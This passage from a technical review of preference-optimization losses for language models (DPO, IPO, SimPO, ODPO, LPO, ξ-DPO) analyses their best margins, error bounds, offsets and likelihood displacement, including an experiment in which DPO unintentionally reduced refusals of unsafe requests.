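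Under the absolute loss, the best margin therefore depends only on which response the majority prefers, not on the size of the majority. We can't recover $p$ from a margin of 2.5, so the loss isn't proper in the sense defined earlier. It is also unstable near an even split. If support for A rises from 49% to 51%, the best margin jumps from $-2.5$ to $2.5$, while under the squared loss it moves from $-0.05$ to $0.05$.

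Whether this matters depends on the goal. A developer who always wants the more popular answer only needs to know which answer that is. RLHF also requires knowing how strongly people prefer it, because the objective balances each response's reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

A run that stops early may preserve some of that strength. Below the target, the average slope of the absolute loss is proportional to $2p-1$, so under plain gradient descent on isolated pairs, the margin of a 90% pair grows four times as fast as that of a 60% pair. If training ends before either margin reaches 2.5, the two are still in a 4 to 1 ratio, as they are at the minimum of the squared loss. LPO's target is so large per token that its actual runs may well end before the margins reach it. In that case, the useful behaviour comes from where training stops, so an analysis of the minimum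 can't justify it.

*RePO* offers a comparison with a threshold that training does reach. Its loss is $\max(0,\gamma-M)$, where $M$ is the difference in average log-probability per token, without a reference model. A pair below the threshold $\gamma$ gets a gradient of constant weight and a pair above it gets none. Wu and colleagues present this as the limit of SimPO as its $\beta$ grows, because SimPO's smooth weight $\sigma(\beta(\gamma-M))$ turns into an on-off switch. (Strictly, the limit holds only after dividing SimPO's gradient by $\beta$.)

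In their training run, the share of pairs above the threshold rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400, so about half the data had no effect on any given update. Discarding the smooth weighting did no visible harm, since the resulting models won 51.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama3-8B and 66.6% with Gemma2-9B, about as many as SimPO at a large $\beta$. The results were sensitive to $\gamma$, though, and got worse when it was too high. Wu and colleagues tried only values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, whereas LPO sets its target at 2.5 per token on a margin that includes the reference model.

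### A theorem about curvature and coverage

The minimisers describe what happens with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses how far a policy can be from the ideal one when its loss is slightly above its minimum. The ideal policy, $\pi^*$, is the one whose margin minimises the average loss on each pair. For the logistic loss with Bradley-Terry labels, $\pi^*$ is the target policy in DPO's derivation.

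The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- **Bounds.** No log-probability exceeds $R/4$ in size, so every margin lies between $-R$ and $R$, and the loss is bounded as well.
- **Realisability.** The policy class contains $\pi^*$, so one model can have the best margin on all pairs together.
- **Properness.** The best margin on a pair depends only on the preference probability.
- **Coverage.** If a policy's squared error in centred log-probabilities is small on the dataset's responses, it is at most $C$ times larger on the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce.
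- **Curvature.** As margins move away from their best values, the average loss rises at least as fast as $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}$ times the squared distance.

If a policy's average loss is within $\epsilon$ of the benchmark's, then, averaged over prompts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{\kappa}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{\kappa}.$$

The proof follows the error in stages. Curvature turns a small excess loss into a small squared error in the margins, of at most $2\epsilon/\kappa$. Coverage then carries this error over from the dataset to the responses that $\pi^*$ would give, multiplying it by up to $C$. A last step converts the error in log-probabilities into a KL divergence, which is where $e^R$ comes in. With more data $\epsilon$ shrinks, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. (The lemmas in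 the February 2025 version give a factor of $C$ in the first term too, so the constants are not exact.)

This is an error bound, the third kind of justification, and it doesn't rely on DPO's argument about rewards. It favours the squared loss, whose curvature is the same at every margin. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as margins grow, so the margin can be far off even when the excess loss is very small.

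The drawback of the squared loss is that one model cannot always achieve all of its best margins. These are proportional to $2p-1$, but a model's margin of A over C must equal its margin of A over B plus its margin of B over C. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, one model can match all three best margins only if 130% prefer A to C, which is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

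### The summarisation test

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on the dataset, for 20,000 steps with either the logistic or the squared loss. They tried three values of $\beta$ for each loss and reported $\beta=0.1$ for the logistic and 0.5 for the squared. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the model's summaries with those of the starting model.

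Both losses improved the model quickly at first. Quality peaked at about 2,000 steps with the logistic loss and then collapsed, whereas with the squared loss it peaked at around the same time and stayed at that level. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply under the logistic loss but only mildly under the squared loss.

| Loss, with reference model | Average margin at the end | Measured curvature |
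|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The curvature figures are with respect to $\beta m$. Taking them with respect to $m$, as the theorem does, multiplies each by $\beta^2$ and gives about 0.0000066 and 0.5, which widens the gap further. The squared loss's margin of 4.7 is harder to explain. Its target at $\beta=0.5$ is 2, so a plain average of 4.7 would mean a higher loss than before training. The figure probably reflects a different setting or a different kind of average.

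The stability result is useful to anyone who can't monitor a run closely. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding of similar peaks, since the two losses gave different results mainly after the peak. The learning rate may have contributed to the collapse, because Agarwal and colleagues used 0.0001, three to ten times the rates in Tang and colleagues' controlled experiment.

Their claim that the experiment confirms the theory is too strong. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and an enormous bound predicts nothing, including a collapse. With $R=73$, the factor $e^R$ is about $10^{32}$. Read literally, the bound is no more informative for the squared loss, because $R/4$ must exceed the size of every log-probability. A response with a log-probability of −42, like the right answer in the blue-sky example, requires an $R$ of at least 168. The theorem is more useful for explaining why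 flat losses are risky than for guaranteeing how a particular model will behave.

The measured curvature also depends on the labels appearing unanimous. On a pair where people split 80 to 20, the average logistic loss rises on both sides of its minimum. Over margins up to 73 at $\beta=0.1$, it meets the theorem's condition with $\kappa$ at about 0.0005, roughly 80 times the measured value on the same scale. The danger from flatness is therefore closely tied to the overfitting that IPO was designed to address.

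### Whether the theorem covers the absolute loss

An absolute loss consists of two straight lines, so it has no curvature. However, the theorem needs curvature only in the average loss around the best margin, and a kink there can replace it if every pair has a clear majority. The average absolute loss has such a kink, and over a bounded range a straight rise from a kink stays above some parabola. With $\beta=0.2$, margins between −10 and 10 and a 60% majority, LPO's absolute term satisfies the condition with $\kappa=0.032$, if one uses a subgradient where the slope is undefined. A squared loss scaled to start at the same height has $\kappa=0.32$. At a 51% majority the absolute loss's $\kappa$ drops to 0.0032, and at an even split it reaches zero.

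Realisability is the real obstacle. The absolute loss needs a margin of exactly $c$ on every pair with a majority. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all three margins would have to equal $c$, yet the third must be the sum of the other two. No policy can do this, however large the network. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the absolute loss whenever a prompt has three responses in a strict order. (Agarwal and colleagues also leave length normalisation out of their analysis, so LPO falls outside it on that count too.)

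A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 93% prefer A to C, which is consistent with Bradley-Terry. If each pair is equally common, and $\beta$ and $c$ are as before, the best margins are:

| Loss | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10.99 | 2.03 | 13.01 |
| Squared | 1.89 | 0.39 | 2.27 |
| Hinge | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
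| Absolute | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |

The absolute loss fails even to rank B above C, as the 60% majority does. Raising B above C would either shrink the margin of A over B or push the margin of A over C past its target, and either change would add more to the loss than agreeing with the majority would remove. The hinge avoids this here because it doesn't penalise a chosen response for being too far ahead. Tang and colleagues cite a theorem that losses in their family recover the correct sign of each preference, but it applies to a model that can score every pair independently. They only conjecture that such results extend to models that give each response a single score, and this example shows that they can fail to extend for the absolute loss.

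### Any curve with any choice model

Agarwal and colleagues study how well a fixed loss performs, whereas Zhou and colleagues ask which losses a theory of human choice permits. They replace Bradley-Terry with a broader model, in which the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is $F(u(y)-u(y'))$. Here $u$ scores each response, and $F$ is any strictly increasing function that takes values between 0 and 1 and satisfies $F(z)+F(-z)\le1$. If the sum is below 1, the remainder is the probability that a person declines to choose. Bradley-Terry is the special case where $F$ is the logistic function, so the sum is always 1 and nobody declines to choose.

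Their main theorem, described earlier, lets a designer combine any strictly monotone curve with any such $F$. The curve need not be convex. This extends the standard theory of proper losses, which leads to convex curves when the model's output is an unrestricted number.

Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex curve, which follows the exponential loss for larger margins but levels off for very negative ones. They used it to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and compared the results with those of the exponential loss. Three settings of the curve won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons, averaged over two runs. They call it a toy experiment. It doesn't include DPO, and it shows only that a non-convex loss can train a model without obvious harm.

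The freedom to combine any curve with any choice model is limited in practice, because training uses the designer's curve for both outcomes, while the theorem uses it for one and derives a matching curve for the other. Suppose we pair the exponential curve $e^{-m}$ with Bradley-Terry and set $\beta=1$. The proof's matching curve is the straight line $m$, and the average loss $p\,e^{-m}+(1-p)\,m$ has its minimum at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as Bradley-Terry requires. Training on preference pairs instead gives an average loss of $p\,e^{-m}+(1-p)\,e^{m}$, whose minimum is at half that margin. Converting this smaller margin into a probability with the logistic function would turn a 90% preference into 75%. Recovering the true probability requires the exponential loss's own matching function, $\sigma(2m)$.

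The theorem also excludes losses whose curves turn upwards, such as the squared loss, which rises past its target, and LPO's absolute loss. Zhou and colleagues list a version of IPO that fits their framework, but its loss stays at zero past the target. Curves that turn upwards can penalise predictions for being correct by too wide a margin, as in the lost preference between B and C. Researchers have long known about this problem in classification, so Zhou and colleagues consider the exclusion reasonable.

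## Offsets: asking for a larger margin

The squared and absolute losses set a target for the margin and penalise any margin above it. A developer can also ask for a larger margin without setting an upper limit, by subtracting a positive number from the scaled margin inside DPO's logistic loss. The loss still falls as the margin grows, but it flattens out at a larger margin than it would without the subtraction. Papers use the words "offset", "margin" and "target" for both designs, although they behave differently once the margin is large.

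| Method | Loss for one pair | Size of the offset | Loss past the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta M-\gamma)$ | the same for every pair | keeps falling |
| ODPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\Delta)$ | grows with how much better the chosen response scored | keeps falling |
| IPO | $\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | the same for every pair | rises |
| LPO, first term | $2\beta\,\lvert\bar m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\rvert$ | the same for every pair | rises |

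In SimPO, as in RePO, $M$ is the difference in average log-probability per token. ODPO, the method from *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keeps DPO's margin $m$.

### How a constant offset stretches preferences

What a constant offset does to the best margin follows from a short calculation, which is worked out here and not taken from the papers. Write $v=\beta m$ for the scaled margin and $\delta$ for the offset. If a fraction $p$ of the labels favour response A and the rest favour B, the average loss is

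$$p\log(1+e^{\delta-v})+(1-p)\log(1+e^{\delta+v}).$$

Both terms contain $+\delta$, because training subtracts the offset from the margin of whichever response the label favours. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1+e^{v-\delta}}{1+e^{-v-\delta}}.$$

With $\rho=p/(1-p)$, this is a quadratic equation in $e^v$, and its positive root gives

$$v=\log\frac{\rho-1+\sqrt{(\rho-1)^2+4\rho e^{-2\delta}}}{2e^{-\delta}}.$$

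At $\delta=0$ the formula reduces to $\log\rho$, which is DPO's answer. For $\delta=1$ the best margins are larger:

| Share preferring A | Best $\beta m$, no offset | Best $\beta m$, $\delta=1$ | Share that DPO's formula would infer from the larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 96% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 99.6% |

With an offset, a larger majority still gives a larger margin, but the margins exaggerate the strength of the preferences. For a nearly even split, the offset multiplies the margin by about $(1+e^\delta)/2$, which is 1.86 when $\delta = 1$. For a nearly unanimous pair, it adds almost exactly $\delta$. On nearly even pairs, an offset of 1 therefore has about the same effect as dividing DPO's $\beta$ by 1.86, so a fair test of an offset should retune $\beta$ for the version without it.

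The best scaled margin can be smaller than the offset. With $\delta=1$, it stays below 1 unless at least about 64% of people agree. If all the labels for an isolated pair agree, the best margin is still infinite, so an offset does not fix the overfitting that IPO was meant to prevent.

The stretched margins are also inconsistent with each other. In the earlier example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 93%, an offset of 1 gives best scaled margins of 3.10 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 3.54 for A over C. But any policy's margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, which here is 3.83. So if labels follow Bradley-Terry and a prompt has three responses, plain DPO allows one policy to have the best margin on every pair, but with an offset no policy can, and the result depends on how often each pair occurs.

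### SimPO's offset in practice

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen) justifies the offset by analogy with classification, where a larger margin between classes often helps a classifier on new data. It recommends a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ gives an offset of 0.2 to 0.75 in log-probability per token, well below LPO's 2.5.

They also removed each part of the loss in turn. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's responses to 805 instructions with its own. Both starting models have 7 billion parameters.

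| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

The offset added 4.7 points for the first model and 1.2 for the second. As $\gamma$ increased, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. The chosen responses also became less probable on average. A larger offset keeps the gradient on each pair large for longer, which may help the model rank more pairs correctly. It also exaggerates every preference, which could explain why the responses eventually get worse.

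Dividing by length seems to matter more than the offset in this table. Meng and colleagues argue that a sum of log-probabilities disadvantages long responses, so a model trained on the sum has to inflate the probability of long responses whenever the chosen one is longer. Without the division, their model produced long, repetitive text.

However, *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. SimPO scored 30.2% on Mistral-Instruct with length normalisation and 30.5% without it, and on three other set-ups removing it lowered the score by 1.2 to 6.4 points. The size of $\beta$ may explain the disagreement. A sum over hundreds of tokens is hundreds of times larger than an average, so a $\beta$ that suits the average will be far too large for the sum.

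Zhou and colleagues derive length normalisation by looking for the single probability closest, in KL divergence, to all of a response's token probabilities. The result is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is SimPO's average log-probability. A different divergence gives a correction that adds a term proportional to length instead. The derivation shows that the average is a reasonable summary of the token probabilities, but not why human choices should depend on that summary.

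### An offset that grows with the score

ODPO is for data that record how much better one response is than the other, for example because people rated both or because a classifier scored them. DPO uses only the order. Amini and colleagues set the offset to

$$\Delta=\alpha f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w)-\mathrm{score}(y_l)\big),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ controls the strength. At $\alpha=0$ the loss is DPO's.

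The derivation of ODPO starts from a standard way to obtain the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has an estimated reward, $\beta$ times its log-ratio, and a person perceives that reward plus Gumbel noise. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so the chosen response seems better with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$ and seems better by more than $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(\beta m-\Delta)$. ODPO maximises the second probability.

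The probability is correct, but maximising it treats the data as showing only that the perceived gap was *at least* $\Delta$. If the scores give the gap itself, maximum likelihood would use the probability density at $\Delta$. The loss would then be $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\Delta)-\log\sigma(\Delta-\beta m)$, which is lowest at $\beta m=\Delta$ and rises on both sides. So the same noise model would lead to a two-sided target like IPO's, but with a different value for each pair.

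In the experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha=1$, so a score gap of $g$ gives an offset of $\log g$, which is negative when $g$ is below 1. The weight on a pair's first gradient step is proportional to $\sigma(\log g)=g/(1+g)$, compared with one half under DPO. A gap of 2 raises this weight to 0.67, while a gap of 0.01 cuts it to 0.01. ODPO therefore gives almost no weight to pairs with nearly equal scores, and this may matter as much as the larger margins it requires for pairs with larger gaps.

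In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews. The reward was between 0 and 0.5 for a negative review and between 1.5 and 2 for a positive one. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is always negative, and no pair has an offset above $\log 2\approx0.69$. They ran both methods at 14 values of $\beta$, sampled twice from each model, and identified the Pareto front, the results that no other result beats on both reward and KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all the points on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500.

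The second experiment trained GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, to be less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs the two were closer, and ODPO had 57% of the points on the front. If the classifier's scores are probabilities, every gap between them is at most 1, so ODPO never required a larger margin than DPO. Its advantage would then have to come from how it weights the pairs.

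The evidence from summarisation is weaker. The scores there were human ratings on a seven-point scale, so a gap of one point gave an offset of zero and the largest possible gap gave 1.79. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries for 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. The standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%, and one result that high is more likely to occur by chance in five tests than in one.

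A further test on film reviews suggests that the form of the offset matters. Models trained with the logarithm of the score gap reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained with the raw gap needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Raw gaps are never negative and still did better than DPO, so down-weighting near-ties can't fully explain the improvement.

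### Moving the offset into the reference model

Agarwal and colleagues point out in a footnote that one can absorb ODPO's offset into the reference model if $f$ leaves the score gap unchanged. With $\alpha=1$,

$$\beta m-\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w)-\mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\mu(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\mu(y_l)}\right],\qquad \mu(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathrm{score}(y)/\beta}.$$

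(The footnote prints $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times the score, without the exponential, which would give a different offset.)

This version of ODPO is DPO with $\mu$ as its reference model. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry with reward $r$, and the offset changes sign when a label contradicts the scores, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r+\mathrm{score})/\beta}$. This policy maximises the sum of the label reward and the score, so the loss is fully derived for a developer who wants to optimise both. However, if the score is the reward behind the labels, ODPO counts it twice, which is the same as running DPO with half the $\beta$.

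The argument doesn't cover the version that Amini and colleagues tested in their main experiments, because the logarithm of a score gap doesn't split into one term for each response. In the film-review and toxicity data, the response with the higher score is always preferred. For an isolated pair, the best margin is then infinite with or without an offset, so the offset can only change how training approaches it.

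The reference model can't absorb a constant offset either. It would have to favour the chosen response by a fixed amount, so it would have to change whenever a label was reversed.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless claim that SimPO is a special case of DPO. They replace the reference model with a uniform distribution $U$ and define $\gamma=\beta\big(\log U(y_w)-\log U(y_l)\big)$. If the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, a response of $n$ tokens has probability $|V|^{-n}$, which makes

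$$\gamma=\beta\,(n_l-n_w)\log|V|.$$

This offset is zero when the two responses have equal length and otherwise varies from pair to pair. For the blue-sky example, where the responses have 20 and 15 tokens, it is −5.9 with a vocabulary of 128,000 and $\beta=0.1$. After length normalisation, both responses get the same value, $-\log|V|$, so the offset is zero.

To obtain a constant above zero, the proof assumes that chosen and rejected responses come from distinct subsets of the vocabulary, each with its own uniform distribution. With length normalisation, $\gamma$ is then $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the rejected subset's size to the chosen subset's size. For $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=2.5$, the rejected subset would have to contain about 1.5 times as many tokens as the chosen one. Real responses share most of their words, and the same response can be chosen in one comparison and rejected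 in another. Wu and colleagues explain the assumed difference by the higher scores that a reward model gives to chosen responses, but those scores determine the label, not the probability of the response under a uniform distribution. The theorem does establish that SimPO without its offset is length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference model.

AlphaDPO adds a second term to SimPO's constant offset $\gamma$. This term grows with DPO's margin $m$, which is standardised across the dataset and treated as a constant in the gradient, so pairs that the model already separates well get a larger offset. AlphaDPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.0 to 3.1 points over SimPO in four set-ups. Setting $\gamma$ to zero in AlphaDPO lowered performance by 7.5 points on a Llama 3 model but only 0.4 on Mistral-Instruct, so $\gamma$ still helps, but how much depends heavily on the model and data.

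### Proper losses, home advantage and ties

Zhou and colleagues note that offsets like SimPO's had no formal justification, and give one in a lemma. The lemma states that a proper loss stays proper if one multiplies its two halves by the same positive number and adds a constant to one of them. The constant changes the average loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best prediction stays the same. For the logistic loss, the constant becomes a sideways shift of the curve, like $\gamma$.

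But SimPO minimises a different loss from the lemma's. When the label favours A, both use $\log(1+e^{\delta-v})$. When it favours B, the lemma's loss uses $\log(1+e^{v-\delta})$, up to a constant, while SimPO uses $\log(1+e^{v+\delta})$. The lemma's loss subtracts $\delta$ from A's margin whichever response the label favours, and its best margin is $\log\rho+\delta$ for every pair. Statisticians model home advantage in sport the same way, giving the home team the same bonus whether it wins or loses. *SimPO* says in a footnote that its offset is known as home advantage in Bradley-Terry models, but SimPO always subtracts the offset from the winner's margin.

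SimPO's loss on pairs is still proper in a useful sense. The calculation for a constant offset shows that each $p$ has a different best margin, so one can use the formula to recover $p$ from that margin. But the trained model generates text from the stretched margins without converting them back.

The offset can also be read as a change to the choice model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO as introducing a target margin into the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance of preferring A is $\sigma(v-\gamma)$. The chance of preferring B is then $\sigma(-v-\gamma)$, and for positive $\gamma$ the two add up to less than 1. With equal rewards and $\gamma=1$, each is 27%. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, the remaining 46% is the chance that a person declines to choose. Rao and Kupper proposed the same formula in 1967 as a model of ties. This reading excludes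 ODPO's negative offsets, because the two probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

Fitting a model of ties requires data on ties, but ODPO's datasets, for example, leave out pairs with equal scores. Suppose people follow the tie model with an offset of 1, and A's reward exceeds B's by 1. A then wins 50% of the time, B wins 12%, and 38% of comparisons are ties. If the ties are left out, 81% of the remaining labels favour A. From these labels, plain DPO learns a scaled margin of 1.43 and the loss with an offset of 1 learns 2.21, compared with a true value of 1. Leaving out the ties exaggerates the preference, and the offset exaggerates it further. To recover the true value, a developer would have to keep the tied pairs and add a term for the probability of a tie.

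### Setting the margin from the data

None of these arguments determines how large the offset should be, so developers usually find it by trial and error. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose setting it from the data instead. To show how sensitive SimPO is to the offset, they trained Pythia-2.8B with $\gamma$ at 6, 3 and 1. On pairs where the two responses had similar rewards, the win rate rose from 3.2% to 49.5% as $\gamma$ fell. On pairs with a large reward gap, it hardly changed, from 31.5% to 30.2%. But they used $\beta=2$ for the first group and $\beta=10$ for the second, so the per-token offset fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first and only from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of $\beta$.

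Their own loss replaces both settings with a single number. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss compares the ratio

$$\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}$$

with a threshold $\xi$. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ cancels out of it. Below $\xi$ the loss is the squared distance to the threshold, and above it the loss is nearly flat. A threshold of 0.35, which they used for one Llama 3 model, corresponds to a rejected response whose average log-probability is about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's.

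Fan and colleagues compute the ratio for every pair before training. They set $\xi$ at the 95th percentile of these ratios if a strong reward model chose the pairs, and at the 99.9th if a weaker one did. On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in four set-ups, and beat AlphaDPO in three of them. The scores for the other methods exactly match those in the AlphaDPO paper, so they probably come from that paper and not from new runs.

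The percentile still has to be chosen. They varied it on two datasets, and on both, their setting was the best of three on the benchmark that supplies the main scores. The win rate moved by only about 1 point within the ranges they tried, 90 to 95 and 97 to 99.9. This is good evidence that $\xi$ doesn't need fine tuning within those ranges, but little evidence about values further away.

They also tested a loss that rises again above the threshold. On a Llama 3 model, this change cut the win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the starting model's 24.0%, while a loss that was flat above the threshold scored 57.2%. Treating the offset as an exact target therefore does serious harm in this design. This doesn't show that every two-sided target does, since IPO has one and is listed at 40.6% for the same model.

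## Penalties that keep the chosen response likely

An offset changes the size of the margin the loss requires, but it doesn't control how probability is redistributed among the responses. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the only preference in the data is for A over B. Training could end at either of the two policies listed under the reference model in this table.

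| Policy | A | B | C | $s_w$ | $s_l$ | $m$ | DPO loss, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A-heavy | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0102 | 0.90 | −3.71 | 4.61 | 0.49 |
| C-heavy | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9495 | −2.08 | −6.68 | 4.61 | 0.49 |

Both trained policies make A 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. But the C-heavy policy outputs C 95% of the time, and nobody has compared C with anything. The penalty $\max(0,-s_w)$, which LPO took from DPO-Positive, is zero for the A-heavy policy and about 2.08 for the C-heavy one.

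The penalty still leaves some ambiguity. The policy (0.4, 0.004, 0.596) has the same DPO loss and a penalty of zero, yet it makes C three times as likely as before.

The example shows that DPO's loss permits likelihood displacement, not that training will produce it. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability), a gradient step on this pair would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. A could only become more likely, and training would reach the 100 to 1 ratio at probabilities of about (0.94, 0.01, 0.05). A real language model computes its logits from shared parameters, so a step that changes A's and B's logits can also change C's.

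### Which pairs cause displacement

Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive, blamed the fall in the chosen response's likelihood on pairs with a small edit distance, such as two worked solutions that differ in one number. Their analysis covers simple cases in which the responses differ by a single token.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) studied how displacement develops during training. They trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. Under DPO, the chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unseen responses became more likely. They explain that once the rejected response is very improbable, the gradient on the chosen response shrinks. The chosen response's probability can then fall too if it shares tokens with the rejected one. They argue this last step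 informally, and they note that the toy network is trained on the same data far more often than a real model would be.

The most precise account comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, who also coined the term "likelihood displacement". A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has a vector of its own, $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$. Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter and assume infinitely small gradient steps. For a single pair of one-token responses, they prove that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

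$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The sum is large when the vectors of other likely tokens point along $W_w-W_l$, the direction in which training moves $h$.

A one-dimensional version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly it expresses agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $-1-(-2)=+1$, which is towards "Yes". Suppose also that A is "No", B is "Never" and C is "Yes" in the opening example, and that the token vectors stay fixed. When the margin reaches 1, the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20 and that of "Yes" has risen from 0.20 to 0.73.

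This can also happen in real models. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

For longer responses, the theorem adds a dependence on the hidden embeddings at every token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses, a simplified version of the extra term is

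$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. The exact expression in the theorem weights each pair of tokens by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive and replaced them all with 1, so the score is a heuristic based on the theorem.

They tested it by sorting a public preference dataset by CHES score and training on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test, which counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation, at least for general instruction data.

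### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals. Both chat models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For those pairs, a reward model chose the better response.

DPO made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal in a pair probably also lowered that of the other, which made compliant answers more likely. Training separately on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect.

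Adding a loss term for the chosen response's likelihood prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further, so in this case filtering the data worked better than changing the loss.

### DPO-Positive and added likelihood terms

DPO-Positive puts its penalty inside the logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m-\lambda\max(0,-s_w)\,]\big).$$

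While $s_w$ is negative, the bracket equals $(1+\lambda)s_w-s_l$, so the loss pushes the chosen response up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Displacement can still occur, because a large enough fall in the rejected response's likelihood compensates for a fall in the chosen one's. LPO adds its penalty outside the main loss, so the push back towards the reference model does not fade as the margin grows.

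The penalty becomes a problem when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% prefer A to B, one label in five marks B as chosen, and for those labels the penalty discourages lowering B's probability. At the start of training, lowering that probability reduces DPO-Positive's average loss only if $\lambda<(2p-1)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer A. For $p=0.8$ the limit is 3. With $\lambda=10$, the best policy keeps B's probability at 0.4 and gives A at most 0.6, a margin of 0.41, whereas DPO's best margin at $\beta=0.1$ is 13.9. The penalty can therefore prevent the model from learning a clear majority preference, and $p$ can no longer be recovered from the best policy, as it could be with a proper loss.

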